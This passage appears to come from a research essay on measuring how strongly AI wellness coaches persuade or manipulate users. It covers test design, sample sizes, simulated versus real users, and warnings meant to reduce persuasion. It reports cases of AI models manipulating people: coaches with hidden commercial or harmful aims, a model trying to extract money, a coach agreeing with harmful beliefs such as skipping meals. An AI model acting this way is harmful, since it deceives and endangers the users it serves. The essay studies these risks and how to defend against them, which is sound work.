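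Assessors can ignore persuasive strength when a wellness deployment's aim is clearly harmful, but not when the aim is unclear. If they know that an AI coach is secretly promoting a risky supplement, they don't need to know how well it does so. But if a coach praises users for eating less, its instructions may contain nothing obviously wrong, so assessors need to know whether the praise changes what people eat.

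Using persuasive strength as a trigger for extra safeguards is the best of the four options for most wellness products, because a false alarm adds safeguards rather than banning the product. The operator might have to disclose what it earns from each recommendation, screen users for eating disorders, and let someone outside the company check a sample of conversations. These safeguards should also apply without any test when the operator sells what the coach recommends, because the operator already has a motive to steer users.

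A dishonest operator could show the assessor harmless instructions and restore the hidden ones later. A company that hosts the model could compare the two versions. But if the operator ran an open model on its own computers, an outsider would have no easy way to check.

### What a usable test would look like

The test should randomly assign likely users of the app to three groups. One receives no message about the product. The second reads material by a professional copywriter who has the same facts, brief and freedom to persuade as the model. The third uses the coach for several weeks with the product's real instructions, user data and reminders.

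Comparing the coach against no message at all measures its full effect, which the supplement experiment couldn't do, and comparing it against the copywriter estimates its uplift.

The main outcome should be whether people buy the promoted product in particular when they could keep the money instead. About six weeks later, the researchers should ask who is still taking it, because much of the effect may have faded by then.

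The assessor should report efficacy and propensity separately because they call for different fixes. A coach that often uses guilt but sells nothing needs its instructions changed, while a polite coach that sells a great deal may need limits on what it can recommend.

Propensity is hard to measure from a transcript. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had two researchers label the manipulative tactics in 100 AI replies. The researchers' agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. Any propensity score therefore needs human checks and a stated margin of error.

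For a yes-or-no outcome such as a purchase, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share who buy in the comparison group and *p*₂ is the share who buy after using the coach. The 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the coach raises purchases from 10% to 12%, the calculation is

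7.84 × (0.090 + 0.106) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,800 people per group

| Rise in the share who buy | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 10% to 13% | 1,800 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 |
| 10% to 11% | 14,700 |

Tests of belief can use fewer participants. Smith and colleagues calculated that they needed about 130 people per group to detect a standardised effect of 0.35. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect of 0.10 would require about 12 times as many people, or 1,600 per group.

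Continued use is harder to test than purchases because fewer people reach that stage. If 40% of buyers in each group keep taking the supplement, the test compares 4% with 4.8% of participants, which requires about 10,300 people per group. In most tests, the six-week result could only be a rough guide.

A test designed to detect a rise from 10% to 12% would have to recruit about 14,400 people across the three groups if a fifth of them drop out. Smith and colleagues paid $14 an hour for a half-hour session, so one session each would cost about $100,000 at that rate, and several weeks of coaching would cost more. Many small operators could not afford this, though a large developer could. An honest operator with a million users could get much of the same information by randomly switching off the coach's recommendation for a few thousand of them, but this would be ethical only if the product was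 safe enough to sell.

### Testing harm without causing it

Researchers can't ethically measure persuasion by urging people to take something dangerous. Akbulut and colleagues used low-stakes outcomes for this reason, and because small harms to individuals can add up across a society. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the researchers also avoided extreme subjects such as self-harm and told participants about the hidden incentives afterwards. They warn that their results may understate manipulation when more is at stake.

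An invented product can't injure anyone, but it is a reasonable stand-in only for something unfamiliar, not for a medicine someone has taken for years.

Another option is to test how well the model promotes a healthy act that resembles the harmful one. A daily walking plan could stand in for a strict diet, because both require repeated effort, and booking a check-up could stand in for a single purchase, because both are done once. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could argue for a conspiracy theory about as well as against it, which gives this approach some support, at least for people who are undecided.

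A model might encourage walking but refuse to encourage starvation, so the researchers would also need to test whether it accepts the harmful task. Suppose a model used as a wellness coach raises the share of people who start a walking plan by 4 percentage points, and it agrees to encourage starvation in half of its test conversations. A first guess at the harmful effect would be half of 4, or 2 percentage points. The true effect could be lower if people resist harmful advice, or higher among people who already want to diet.

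### How simulated users differ from real people

Researchers can also have another AI play the user. This is inexpensive and harms no one, but simulated users are often much easier to persuade than real ones.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tested messages about climate change and plastic waste on about 1,200 Americans and two similarly large sets of simulated people, one copying the real participants' traits and the other entirely invented. The real participants barely changed their views. After adjusting for starting beliefs, final belief in climate change was 7.5 points higher on a 100-point scale among the copies than among the real participants, and 11.1 points higher among the invented participants.

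In one test of outright manipulation, a model tries to get someone to hand over money by any means. OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57% for GPT-4o when an AI played the target. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a few dozen people who had received no special training, and 32.4% agreed to pay. These people knew no real money would change hands, so the true gap between AI and human targets may be larger.

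Simulated users can change which persuader looks best as well as exaggerate effects, so researchers can't correct for them by reducing every effect by the same amount. Moore and colleagues compared five leading models with a crude program that only repeated that a claim was true or false. Against ordinary simulated users, the program came first or second out of six. It came last against a simulator that tracked a person's related beliefs and updated them mathematically.

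The more elaborate simulator is promising, but the evidence that it behaves like a person is limited. An AI judge rated its conversations about as humanlike as real ones, but its predictions of what people came to believe were only slightly more accurate than those of the ordinary simulators.

Simulated users may also resist false claims too strongly. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) used 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly agreed or disagreed with a user's opinion, and compared the user's actual reply with one written by an AI playing the user. Real people objected after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. GPT-6 Luna, the main simulator, objected 27.1% of the time in both cases.

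The gap was largest when the chatbot agreed with an opinion that an AI judge considered wrong. Real users objected 12.2% of the time, while Luna objected 58.1% of the time, sometimes by correcting the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT model and two Claude models distinguished agreement from disagreement more like people do, but they still objected too often overall.

A test with simulated users could make a dangerous coach look safe if the coach tells users what they already want to hear. For example, if someone believes that skipping meals is healthy and the coach agrees, a simulated user might argue back where a real one would carry on. Huang's data came from general conversations, so researchers still need to check whether this holds for health.

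Other health research gives similar reasons for caution about simulated users. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers replaced each person in a randomised study with a simulated user. The models did better with simulated users than with real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), where AI agents carried out tasks for users, simulations underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

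Human raters were more favourable in *Ask or Answer* (2026), giving simulated health users an average of 3.87 out of 5 for matching their assigned health knowledge and beliefs. But a simulated user can stay in character without changing its mind the way a real person would. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental health chatbots, notes that it is also unclear what simulated conversations should be compared with to judge their realism. Therapy transcripts are a poor standard, because people talk more directly to chatbots than to therapists.

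Predicting belief change from a finished conversation is not yet a good substitute for asking people. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes, the best of four models. Its typical error was 20 points out of 100, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change for everyone.

Simulations are still useful for early screening. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes using them to find promising versions of a health app, which researchers then test with real people. In a safety assessment, a simulation could screen out a version that real people would find persuasive, so an assessor should also test some of the versions that looked weak in simulation.

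### Making people harder to persuade

An operator or regulator could try to make users more resistant to the coach instead of weakening it. Fan and colleagues built a 15-minute game in which people play a language model in training. Players predict words, imitate good answers and choose the better of two replies, while learning how a model can become biased or persuasive. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. Both groups then talked to an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to extract money or recommended a hotel.

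Among the 274 participants, the game cut the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96). If the average effect applied to the money test, the share who agreed to pay would fall from 32.4% to about 22%. Given the interval, the true effect could also be close to zero. The researchers did not test health advice or check whether the protection lasted.

The game reduced donations to charity as well as payments to the manipulative AI, though the study was too small to compare the tasks reliably. A smoker who played the game might therefore become less responsive to a coach trying to help. The game also raised people's AI literacy scores, but those scores did not explain why they were harder to persuade.

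A short warning may work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that companies or others can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced the change in political attitudes by 48% (interval 37% to 60%), or about 2 points out of 100. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for had no detectable extra benefit.

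Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. The difference may be that Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned a possible motive, while the label identified only the author. The warning did not detectably reduce people's general trust in AI, but the researchers did not test whether it would also weaken useful health advice. People might also stop noticing a warning they saw every day in a coaching app.

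Smith and colleagues tested a more detailed approach, an interface called DISARM that labels manipulative replies during the conversation, highlights the wording and explains what the AI may be trying to achieve. Among 488 people who asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, those without the labels moved 15.3 points towards that aim, and those with the labels moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

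However, DISARM got its labels from the manipulative AI, which recorded each tactic before using it. A dishonest operator would not provide that information, and the researchers found that labelling the text without it was unreliable. The 78% is therefore closer to what a very good detector might achieve than to what an outsider could do now. Even with the labels, people raised no objection in about 40% of their messages.

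If a warning halved the weight-loss coach's effect on purchases, the middle estimate would fall from about three serious injuries per million users to between one and two. But the operator has no reason to display a warning that reduces its sales, so the model's developer or a regulator would have to require it. A warning may also do little for someone who already wants to starve and asks the coach for help, because that person isn't trying to resist the coach's advice.
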